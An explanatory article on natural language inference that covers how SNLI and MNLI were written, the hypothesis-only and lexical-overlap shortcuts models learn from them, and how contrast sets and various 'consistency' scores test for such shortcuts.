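# Contrast sets for natural language inference: what label-changing edits reveal about shortcuts

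## What is natural language inference, and what counts as a shortcut?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. A person or program labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. The standard is ordinary human judgement, not formal proof. Some datasets merge contradiction and neutral into a single "not entailed" label.

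The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is enough to show all three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used it in their instructions to the people who wrote the dataset for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

| Label | Hypothesis | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
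| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Nothing in the premise settles the dogs' age or purpose. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The last row depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific would not contradict one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, since there could be two boats. Contradictions would then be very rare, so Bowman and colleagues tied each pair of sentences to a single photograph.

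NLI became a standard test of language understanding because a correct answer can depend on almost anything in a sentence, including word meaning, tense, quantity and what a pronoun refers to. A model can do well at it without other skills, such as writing fluent text.

### How people wrote the two main datasets

Most of the research on shortcuts in NLI uses two English datasets. The Stanford corpus, SNLI, has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Almost all of its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. Bowman and colleagues showed the captions, without the photographs, to about 2,500 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). For each caption, they asked a worker to write three new ones: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false.

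Captions describe simple, visible scenes, which limits what SNLI can test. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, or MNLI, to widen the range. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. The 392,702 training pairs cover five of the genres. The "matched" test set covers the same five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. The writing task was almost the same as SNLI's. The 387 workers read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

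For the development and test pairs, four more workers chose a label without seeing the writer's, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. This label matched the one the writer intended for 91.2% of the checked pairs in SNLI and 92.6% in MNLI. So the labels are mostly sound, and the problem is in how people wrote the sentences.

Workers who have to write hundreds of false sentences find quick ways to do it, such as inserting "not". Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, points out that they had much less reason to use the word when writing entailed sentences, so "not" in the hypothesis became associated with contradiction. Datasets are usually split at random into training and test items, which copies this association into both parts. The SNLI split keeps each caption within one part, and the MNLI split does the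 same for each premise, but neither keeps each worker's sentences within one part.

Individual workers' quirks seem to be a small part of the problem in MNLI. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that one worker wrote nearly a tenth of the MNLI pairs they studied. Including each item's writer in a model's input raised its MNLI accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%. They also held out all of one worker's items for testing, then moved some of them into the training set. This raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points on two question-answering datasets but made little difference on MNLI. The larger part of the problem would be habits that most workers share, which would remain even if different workers wrote the training and test sets.

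In-distribution accuracy is a model's score on test items collected in the same way as the training items. Papers and leaderboards usually report this number.

### Two ways of using a model

A fine-tuned encoder learns the task from the dataset. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced, is the standard example. Its training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, using books and English Wikipedia. For the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers join each premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between the sentences and a special marker in front. The network's output at that marker is a vector C. One new layer, a matrix W with a row for each label, converts it into three probabilities:

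p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Fine-tuning then adjusts W and all the other weights to make the correct labels more probable. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on the matched MNLI test set. RoBERTa, a successor pretrained on much more text, and ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder, use the same fine-tuning stage.

A prompted language model receives an instruction, the premise and the hypothesis, and replies with a label. Some prompts also include a few solved items before the test item. In *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), each solved item is a message with the two sentences, followed by a reply with the correct label. Prompting barely worked in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that all but the largest GPT-3 model scored about 33%, which is chance, on ANLI, a dataset whose writers were trying to fool strong models. More recently, Talman and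 Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured 88.9% on MNLI for the language model Qwen3.8-27B with no solved examples in the prompt, slightly above the 87.8% of a RoBERTa encoder they had fine-tuned on MNLI.

An encoder learns what "contradiction" means from several hundred thousand crowd-written pairs, so it can use anything that correlates with the label in those pairs, including shortcuts. A prompted model starts from the ordinary meaning of the word, though its pretraining text may include copies of the dataset.

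### Hypothesis-only cues

A shortcut is a rule that predicts labels well in a dataset but is not the relation the task is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example of a network trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

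The clearest sign of a shortcut in NLI is a model that can predict the label without seeing the premise. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, whose genres were not in the training data, against a baseline of about 35%. Accuracy fell by less than two points when the genre changed, so most of what the classifier had learned came from the way people write hypotheses and not from the source texts.

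A model could use several hypothesis-only cues to guess the label. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" are associated with contradiction, as is "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a caption. "Cat" is too, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses add detail that the premise cannot confirm, such as "tall", "sad" or a clause with "because". Entailed hypotheses tend to be vaguer than their premises, with words like "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Two of those words appear in the example answer that Bowman and colleagues gave their workers, "There are animals outdoors", and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example set the pattern. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

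Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. It beat the most-common-label score on six of them, reaching 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. On the other four it gained nothing, so hypothesis-only cues are common in NLI data but not inevitable. Poliak and colleagues also measured how strongly a single word w gives away a label l:

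p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In a three-label dataset, a value near one third means that the word does not help predict the label, and a value of 1 means that the word determines it.

The cues remain because the datasets have not changed. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, repeated the experiment on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, which scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always with the label contradiction. The phrase "a human" occurs with the label entailment 93% of the time. The 61.6% is lower than the 2018 figures even though the model is newer, so any single hypothesis-only score is better read as a minimum for how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

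Román Jaimes, who later made edited items from hypotheses with such phrases, argues that accuracy between chance and 61.6% probably comes from the cues. The experiment does not establish this, because a network that receives both sentences may get the same items right by comparing them, which a network without the premise cannot do. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI from hypotheses and 91% from full pairs, and when they rewrote premises so that the cue pointed to the wrong label, the full model usually followed the premise. A wider study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), had more mixed results. Models with the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

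There is other evidence that NLI models sometimes rely on cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model used the cues, but the hard items might also be harder for a careful reader. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which RoBERTa received premises that carried no useful information. Its accuracy was still 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, and on the hard ones it did worse than random guessing. The model had certainly learned the cues, although it had little else to use when the premise was uninformative.

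Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found signs that prompted models use the same cues. They had new items written about Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of their eight language models could have seen. Some items imitated the style of MNLI, and others avoided the best-known cues. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others. When the sentences were intact, the models labelled 93–98% of the items that avoided the cues correctly, so they could draw the inference without the cues even though they benefited from them when present. The sets are small (168 and 148 items), but the difference between them was in the same direction for every model.

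### Lexical overlap

A second shortcut, lexical overlap, does use the premise but ignores its word order. It is the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Here the rule correctly predicts entailment. It also predicts entailment when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong because the judge paid the actor. No hypothesis-only cue could separate these two items, because their hypotheses are identical.

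The rule comes from the writing task, since deleting words from a caption is a quick way to get a true sentence. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Because the three labels are about equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments.

In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule to everything else. McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set in which word-matching rules of this kind fail on half the pairs.

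### When the shortcut and the task agree

An ordinary test set can barely detect whether a model relies on the overlap rule. The 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the rule make up about 0.07% of the training data. If the test items follow the same pattern, as a random split more or less guarantees, a test set of 10,000 has about seven such pairs. A model that always applied the rule would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point by getting them wrong, which is too little to notice on a leaderboard.

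Hypothesis-only cues are less reliable and much more widespread. They cannot produce a score near 90% on their own, but a model that combines them with comparing the sentences can. One model might compare the sentences every time and make occasional mistakes, while another might use the cue where there is one and compare the sentences only in the remaining cases. Both could have the same in-distribution accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that no score on test data from the same source as the training data can distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut that fits equally well.

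In the example of the two dogs in the field, a model that connects dogs with animals and fields with the outdoors will label "There are animals outdoors" as entailment. So will a model that has only learned how often "animals" and "outdoors" appear in true captions. If the premise changes to "Two dogs are sleeping in a kitchen" and the hypothesis stays the same, the first model should switch to contradiction, but the second will still predict entailment.

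## What is a contrast set, and how is it scored?

A label-changing edit is a small rewrite that changes the correct label, such as moving the two dogs from a field to a kitchen. The original item and the edited one form a small contrast set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They recommended that anyone who publishes a language dataset also edit some of its test items by hand and publish the edited versions as a second, stricter test.

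### The definition

Take an original item x with the correct label y. In NLI, x is a premise and a hypothesis together. Gardner and colleagues call it the pivot. Then choose a measure d of the distance between two items, and a small number ε. All the items x′ that lie closer to x than ε, each with its own correct label y′, make up the "local decision boundary" around x:

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}

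A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this collection. Its makers usually pick items with y′ ≠ y, but the definition does not require it. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for several datasets, including MATRES, which is about the order of events in news articles. Some of their MATRES edits are label-preserving, meaning that they swap two clauses without changing the correct answer.

A decision boundary is normally the line or surface that separates one class from another. Such a boundary is hard to picture for sentences, so the definition uses the labelled items themselves. The distance is also hard to define precisely, and in practice Gardner and colleagues never calculate d or ε. Instead, an expert reads the original and writes a similar item that differs in a meaningful way.

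### Why a simple rule can score well

The reasoning behind contrast sets starts from a picture of a plane with points in two colours that only a winding line can separate. If the people collecting the points miss whole regions of the plane, a straight line may be enough to separate the points they have. If they then split those points at random, the test points have the same gaps as the training points, so the straight line scores well on both.

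Language has too many possible sentences to fix a test set by filling every gap. A contrast set instead fills in the small area around one test example, with examples from both sides of the correct boundary between labels. A model that has learned a simpler boundary will get some of them wrong.

SNLI has one such gap around the cue words "sleeping" and "cat". A premise that describes a sleeping cat entails the hypothesis that a cat is sleeping, but the workers rarely wrote such pairs.

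A larger dataset would have the same gaps. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a simple model of a biased writer. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and that a word w is equally common under both in an unbiased sample. Whenever the writer comes up with an item that contains w and has label 0, they throw it away with probability r. Half of the items with w have label 1, and the writer keeps them all. The other half have label 0, and the writer keeps a share 1 − r of those. Among the items that remain,

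p(1 | w) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0, the word does not help predict the label. With r = ½, it predicts label 1 two times out of three, and with r = 1 it always does. The number of items does not appear in the formula, so collecting more from the same writers only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased value. The model is a rough description of the outcome and offers little insight into how writers think. When the same researchers tested the roughly 28,000 different words in SNLI for this kind of imbalance, they found far more cases than earlier work had. Even "for" and "to" are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment.

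The edits should be small so that most of the original's cues stay in place while the correct label changes. For example, the words "animals" and "outdoors" remained when the dogs moved to the kitchen.

### How contrast sets differ from other tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered until a model gets it wrong, usually without changing the correct label. Gardner and colleagues describe this as "almost the methodological opposite" of a contrast set, in which the label usually changes. An attacker also searches for alterations by watching the model's answers. The writer of a contrast set should not look at any model's answers, because items written that way would mostly reflect that one model's weaknesses.

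Adversarial examples usually keep the correct label, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a second kind, in which the correct label changes and the model's answer stays the same. The usual kind exploits over-sensitivity, where the model changes an answer it should keep, while the second exploits under-sensitivity, where the model keeps an answer it should change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against the usual kind made models worse at the second, because a model that has learned to ignore small changes will ignore some that matter. If a model repeats its old answer after a label-changing edit, the edited item is much like an adversarial example of the second kind, except that nobody selected it for making the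 model fail.

Attacks on text also change the correct label by accident. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, ran five common attack methods on 100 MNLI items and had GPT-4 judge whether each altered item kept its original label. For three of the methods, GPT-4 judged that about 40% of the altered items no longer had that label. They estimate that GPT-4 was wrong 10–20% of the time, but even with that error rate, many of the model answers counted as mistakes were probably correct.

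A challenge set, such as HANS, is a collection of items that target a known weakness, often written from scratch. A model may score low on one partly because its sentences look nothing like the training data. Contrast sets avoid most of this problem because each one starts from an ordinary test item and keeps its topic and style. Some older challenge sets also consist of minimally different sentences. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues added the practice of editing existing test items, grouping the variants of each one and scoring each group as a whole.

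CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering, is the closest relative. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple labelled examples of one ability, such as handling negation.
- An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit and checks that the prediction stays the same. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline, for example, should not affect whether a model classifies the tweet as positive.
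- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the prediction a known way. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the prediction more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions with each other, so they work on unlabelled text and testers can run them in bulk. But a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer both times. In a contrast set, every item has its own correct label, so a model that is wrong both times fails.

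### The ten-dataset study

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its original authors, wrote the edits. An edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items. Sentence parsing took much longer, about 15 minutes per edit, because few sentences could be changed in the right way. For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the best available in 2020, trained it on the ordinary training data, and tested it on the original and the edited items. Contrast consistency, in the last column, is the share of contrast sets in which the model got every item right, including the original.

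| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
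| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| QUOREF | Questions that depend on who a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long, how often or when things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows are not comparable because some scores are plain accuracy, others give partial credit, and the sets differ in size. IMDb has one edited review per set, whereas BoolQ has nearly five edited questions. If the BoolQ model's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got only about one set in six entirely right. It got 59.0% of sets entirely right, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain sets.

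Performance fell most on DROP, by 25.7 points. Its editors also sorted 100 of the edits by type, which revealed differences that you can't see in a single accuracy figure. The model scored 67.5 where the edit added a reasoning step, 53.2 where it reversed part of the meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 where it changed the order of events.

The edited items might have been harder than the originals. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and one edited version of each for four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, but by 6.8 on QUOREF, from 95.2 to 88.4. The model's score on QUOREF fell by 15.1 points, so harder items may account for a good part of that drop. There are no human scores for the other six datasets, which include DROP and BoolQ.

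The ten datasets did not include SNLI or MNLI, so the study gives no estimate of how much an NLI model's performance drops on contrast sets. PERSPECTRUM is probably the closest to NLI in form, since its model also reads two short texts and judges how one relates to the other. It had the smallest drop in performance of the ten.

Its models are also old. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, without the parsing task, on the language model Flan-T5-11B, prompted with eight solved examples. Contrast consistency was much higher than in 2020 on IMDb, QUOREF, ROPES and MC-TACO, but it was high in absolute terms only on IMDb. It had not clearly improved on BoolQ and DROP, even though the model's ordinary test scores were better than the 2020 ones on almost every dataset. Getting the model to reason step by step did not help on any of the datasets. Flan-T5 had already been trained on the training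 data of all these datasets, so the test somewhat favored the model.

### Why failure is informative and success is not proof

A model that has learned the intended relation, at least in the neighbourhood of x, should label every item in that neighbourhood correctly, so a single wrong answer refutes the claim that it has. Right answers don't prove the claim, because nobody can write out and label all the neighbours, and a typical contrast set has between one and five. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Contrast consistency is an upper bound because adding an item to a set can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse.

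A model can pass this contrast set by using a shortcut. It could predict contradiction whenever "sleeping" appears in either sentence, and otherwise predict entailment if the hypothesis contains "animals" or "outdoors". This rule gives the right answer both for the dogs running in the field and for the dogs sleeping in the kitchen. The model would fail a third item in which the dogs are sleeping in the field, because it would predict contradiction even though there are still animals outdoors. A model using some other shortcut would still pass all three items.

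Every other finite test, including the ordinary test set, has the same limitation, but a failure on a contrast set is easier to interpret. When a model gets the original right and the edited version wrong, it either ignored the few words that differ or got their effect wrong. This does not always mean that it used a shortcut. A model could fail on the kitchen example because it has not learned that kitchens are indoors. The failure counts only if the edited item has the right label.

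### Scores that share the name "consistency"

Researchers use "consistency" for several different measurements. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research since 2019 and found no commonly agreed definition, and some definitions contradicted others. The confusion is serious for label-changing edits, because a model that gives the same answer before and after the edit is consistent in the everyday sense but has answered at least one of the two examples incorrectly.

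Write f(x) for the model's answer to x. With N contrast sets, the score that Gardner and colleagues use is

contrast consistency = (1/N) × the number of sets in which f(x′) = y′ for every item, the original included

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, define consistency differently. They ran a competition on NLI4CT-P, a set of 5,000 edited statements made from 500 originals, in which the premises are reports of breast cancer trials. It has only two labels, entailment and contradiction. If these are coded as 1 and 0, then |f(x) − f(x′)| is 1 when the model changes its answer after an edit and 0 when it does not. The competition had one score for each type of edit:

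consistency = (1/N) Σ (1 − |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)|), over label-preserving edits

faithfulness = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)|, over label-changing edits whose original the model got right

This kind of consistency is the share of label-preserving edits after which the model repeats its answer, right or wrong. It should be reported alongside faithfulness, because a model that answered "entailment" to everything would score 1 on consistency and 0 on faithfulness. With only two labels, changing a right answer after a label-changing edit always produces another right answer, so faithfulness is the model's accuracy on the label-changing edits whose originals it got right. This would not hold with three labels, because a model could move from entailment to neutral when the correct label was contradiction.

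Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a computer grammar of English to edit SNLI and MNLI items automatically. They call a model consistent on a pair if it gives the same label to the original and the edited item, "whether correct or not", and note in a footnote that this differs from contrast consistency. Their published figures do not match that definition. One of their edits changes the correct label to neutral by putting the premise in the future tense and the hypothesis in the past, and making both passive. On the 37 SNLI items of this type, RoBERTa-large scored 94.59% on the originals and 0.00% on the edited versions, with a consistency of 5.41%. That is 35 correct originals, no correct edited items and two consistent pairs, which would be the two pairs in which both answers were wrong.

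The figures fit a rule that counts a pair as consistent when both answers are right or both are wrong. If the rule instead required the same label for both items, a score of 5.41% would mean that the model changed its answer on 35 of the 37 pairs but never answered neutral, which is hard to believe. After Li and colleagues added edited items to the training data, the same model got every edited item and 91.89% of the originals right, and its consistency was also 91.89%. A same-label rule could not give that score, because the model correctly changed its answer on nearly every pair.

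Separate names would prevent this. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which a language model's verdict on two texts depends on which comes first. It uses "consistency" for making the same choice in both orders and "consistent accuracy" for making the correct choice in both.

### The scores on five pairs

The scores can differ widely for the same answers. In this invented example, the premise is always "Two dogs are running through a field", and the label is either entailment (E) or contradiction (C).

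| Pair | Original hypothesis | Edited hypothesis | Correct labels | Model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The dogs are outdoors. | The dogs are indoors. | E, C | E, C |
| 2 | The animals are running. | The animals are asleep. | E, C | E, E |
| 3 | The dogs are standing still. | The dogs are moving. | C, E | E, C |
| 4 | There are two dogs. | There is a pair of dogs. | E, E | E, E |
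| 5 | The field is empty. | There is nothing in the field. | C, C | E, E |

| Score | Pairs it covers | Pairs that count as a success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on originals | 1–5 | 1, 2, 4 | 60% |
| Accuracy on edited items | 1–5 | 1, 4 | 40% |
| Contrast consistency (Gardner and colleagues) | 1–5 | 1, 4 | 40% |
| Faithfulness (NLI4CT-P) | 1, 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Consistency (NLI4CT-P) | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 100% |
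| Same answer (the definition of Li and colleagues) | 1–5 | 2, 4, 5 | 60% |
| Both right or both wrong (the figures of Li and colleagues) | 1–5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |

A paper could report any of four of these seven numbers as "consistency", and those four range from 40% to 100%. In pairs 1 to 3, where the label changes, each pair meets exactly one of the conditions "same answer" and "both right or both wrong". This is because there are only two labels, so a model that repeats its answer is right exactly once, while a model that changes its answer is either right both times or wrong both times.

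The edit-ignoring baseline is an imagined model, useful for comparison, that gives every edited item the answer it gave the original. Given the original answers in the table, it would score 100% on "same answer" and on the NLI4CT-P version of consistency, 20% on contrast consistency (because of pair 4), and 0% on faithfulness.

### What two accuracies reveal about pairs

Some studies report only the accuracy on the originals, a, and the accuracy on the edited items, b. The share of pairs with both answers right, j, depends on whether the mistakes fall in the same pairs, but it has limits:

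max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because a pair is fully right only when both halves are right, so j cannot exceed a or b. The lower limit comes from spreading the mistakes over as many pairs as possible. If no pair contains two mistakes, a fraction (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the pairs contain one, which leaves a + b − 1 fully right. In the five pairs above, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so j must lie between 0 and 0.4, and its actual value is 0.4.

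The limits on j are close together when the model does well on the originals. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, then j is between 0.6 and 0.7. As long as a + b is at least 1, the limits differ by 1 minus the higher accuracy. So if an NLI model gets 90% of the originals right, its accuracy on the edited items determines its contrast consistency to within ten points. These limits hold only if both accuracies come from the same originals and each original has one edited version.

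If a study reports j as well as a and b, readers can work out how many pairs had two, one or no right answers, because the share with both wrong is 1 − a − b + j. In the parsing data of Gardner and colleagues, each of the 150 pairs contains a phrase that could attach to a verb or to a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The parser was right on 97 originals and 69 edited sentences, and on both in 26 pairs, so it was wrong on both in 10 pairs and right on exactly one in the other 114. Since there were only two plausible attachments, the parser must have attached the phrase the same way before and after the edit in those 114 pairs, about three quarters of the total.

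## How are edited test items made, and can their labels be trusted?

After an edit, the old label may no longer apply, so the item needs a new one. Crowd workers, grammar rules, language models and logic solvers have supplied such labels for NLI or similar tasks. These methods differ in cost and in how reliable their labels are.

### Crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 SNLI pairs, split equally among the three labels. In one task, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the two labels the pair did not have. In another, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice, so each original pair has four edited versions. The new sentence had to fit the target label and make sense, and workers were told to avoid unnecessary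 changes.

One premise reads "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and its original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", is a contradiction. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" to make it an entailment and to "The man wears bifocals" to make it neutral.

Three other workers then checked each edited pair. If all three accepted or all three rejected the label, their decision stood. Otherwise, Kaushik and colleagues reviewed the pair themselves. They kept an original only if each of its two sentences had a valid edit for each of the two new labels, which removed about 9% of the data. The remaining 2,266 originals yielded 6,664 edited pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Each edit took about four minutes and cost $0.65, and each check cost another $0.15.

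These labels, like SNLI's own, are based on the judgement of ordinary readers. The edited premises also guard against hypothesis-only shortcuts by design. An original and its two premise edits share one hypothesis but have three different labels, so a model that sees only the hypothesis will get exactly one of the three right. The edited hypotheses lack this protection, because the workers who wrote them could repeat the habits that produced the original hypothesis-only cues.

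Some of the labels are correct only on a generous reading. One premise describes farmers in a field along with a "lady with a baby and four other children". The original hypothesis, that she has three children, is labeled contradiction, and the edited one, that she has many children, is labeled entailment. A reader has to assume that all five children are hers to accept either label, and also that five is "many" to accept the second.

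### A grammar

Li and colleagues did without human editors. The grammar behind their tool, LIT, is the English Resource Grammar, a set of hand-written rules that took more than twenty years to build. It connects sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning, and it works in both directions. LIT edits a sentence in four steps, and Li and colleagues add a fifth to get the label:

1. **Parse.** A program called ACE uses the grammar to convert the sentence into a syntax tree and a meaning representation. For "Alice saw Bob", the representation has a "see" predicate with Alice and Bob as its arguments, and a feature that places the event in the past.
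2. **Alter the meaning.** To make an it-cleft, which picks out one part of a sentence for emphasis, a rule adds a "be" predicate. Its arguments are Alice and the seeing, and it becomes the main event of the sentence.
3. **Generate.** ACE runs the grammar the other way and lists the sentences that express the new meaning, such as "It is Alice who saw Bob". A string like "Alice may will see Bob" never comes out, because the grammar does not allow it.
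4. **Choose.** GPT-2, an early language model, scores each candidate. LIT keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose words are the most predictable.
5. **Label.** LIT does not produce labels, so Li and colleagues infer the new label from the old one and the type of edit.

They used four basic edits on SNLI and MNLI. The table applies them to the premise "The dog is chasing a ball" and the hypothesis "The dog is eating a bone", a contradiction.

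| Edit | New premise | New hypothesis | New label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It-cleft in both | It is the dog that is chasing a ball. | It is the dog that is eating a bone. | Contradiction |
| Passive in both | A ball is being chased by the dog. | A bone is being eaten by the dog. | Contradiction |
| Different tenses | The dog will be chasing a ball. | The dog was eating a bone. | Neutral |
| "May" in the premise | The dog may be chasing a ball. | The dog is eating a bone. | Neutral |

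The tense edit also works in reverse, with a past premise and a future hypothesis. The it-cleft and passive edits keep the original label. The other two edits change both entailment and contradiction to neutral, so neutral is the only new label. A model's score on these items therefore doesn't measure whether it would notice a change from entailment to contradiction.

The grammar rarely produces ill-formed sentences, but it can produce awkward ones, such as LIT's example "It is not the man that a hat is being worn by." Three graduate students judged 50 sentences for each of eleven types of edit. For each type, a majority of the students found between 82% and 100% of the sentences grammatical. All three accepted every plain present-tense sentence, while past-tense passives had the lowest ratings.

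The larger limitation is that LIT could transform both sentences in only 21.0% of MNLI pairs and 19.7% of SNLI pairs, and any one edit applies to fewer still. Of the 10,000 SNLI development pairs, the "may" edit applies to 905, and the edit with a future premise and a past hypothesis applies to 111. The grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the edited items are probably simpler than typical pairs in the original datasets.

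### Language models

A language model can edit almost any sentence. Román Jaimes used one to make items that counteract the hypothesis-only cues in SNLI. The first step is to find the cues, by giving each two-word phrase w a score for each label l:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The first factor gives more weight to common phrases, and its logarithm keeps very common ones from dominating. The second factor is zero when the phrase does not help predict the label. "Nobody is", which always appears with the contradiction label, scores 8.26. "In the" is almost twenty times as frequent but appears with that label only 42% of the time, so it scores a little over 2.

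Román Jaimes then took SNLI items whose hypotheses contain high-scoring phrases and had the model gpt-5-mini change the label by editing as few words of the premise as possible, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. Entailment items became contradictions and contradictions became entailments, while half of the neutral items became entailments and the other half contradictions. For example, for the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the new premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline "inside". For "A tall human standing", the model inserted the word "tall" into a premise about a man in front of a class, which changed neutral to entailment.

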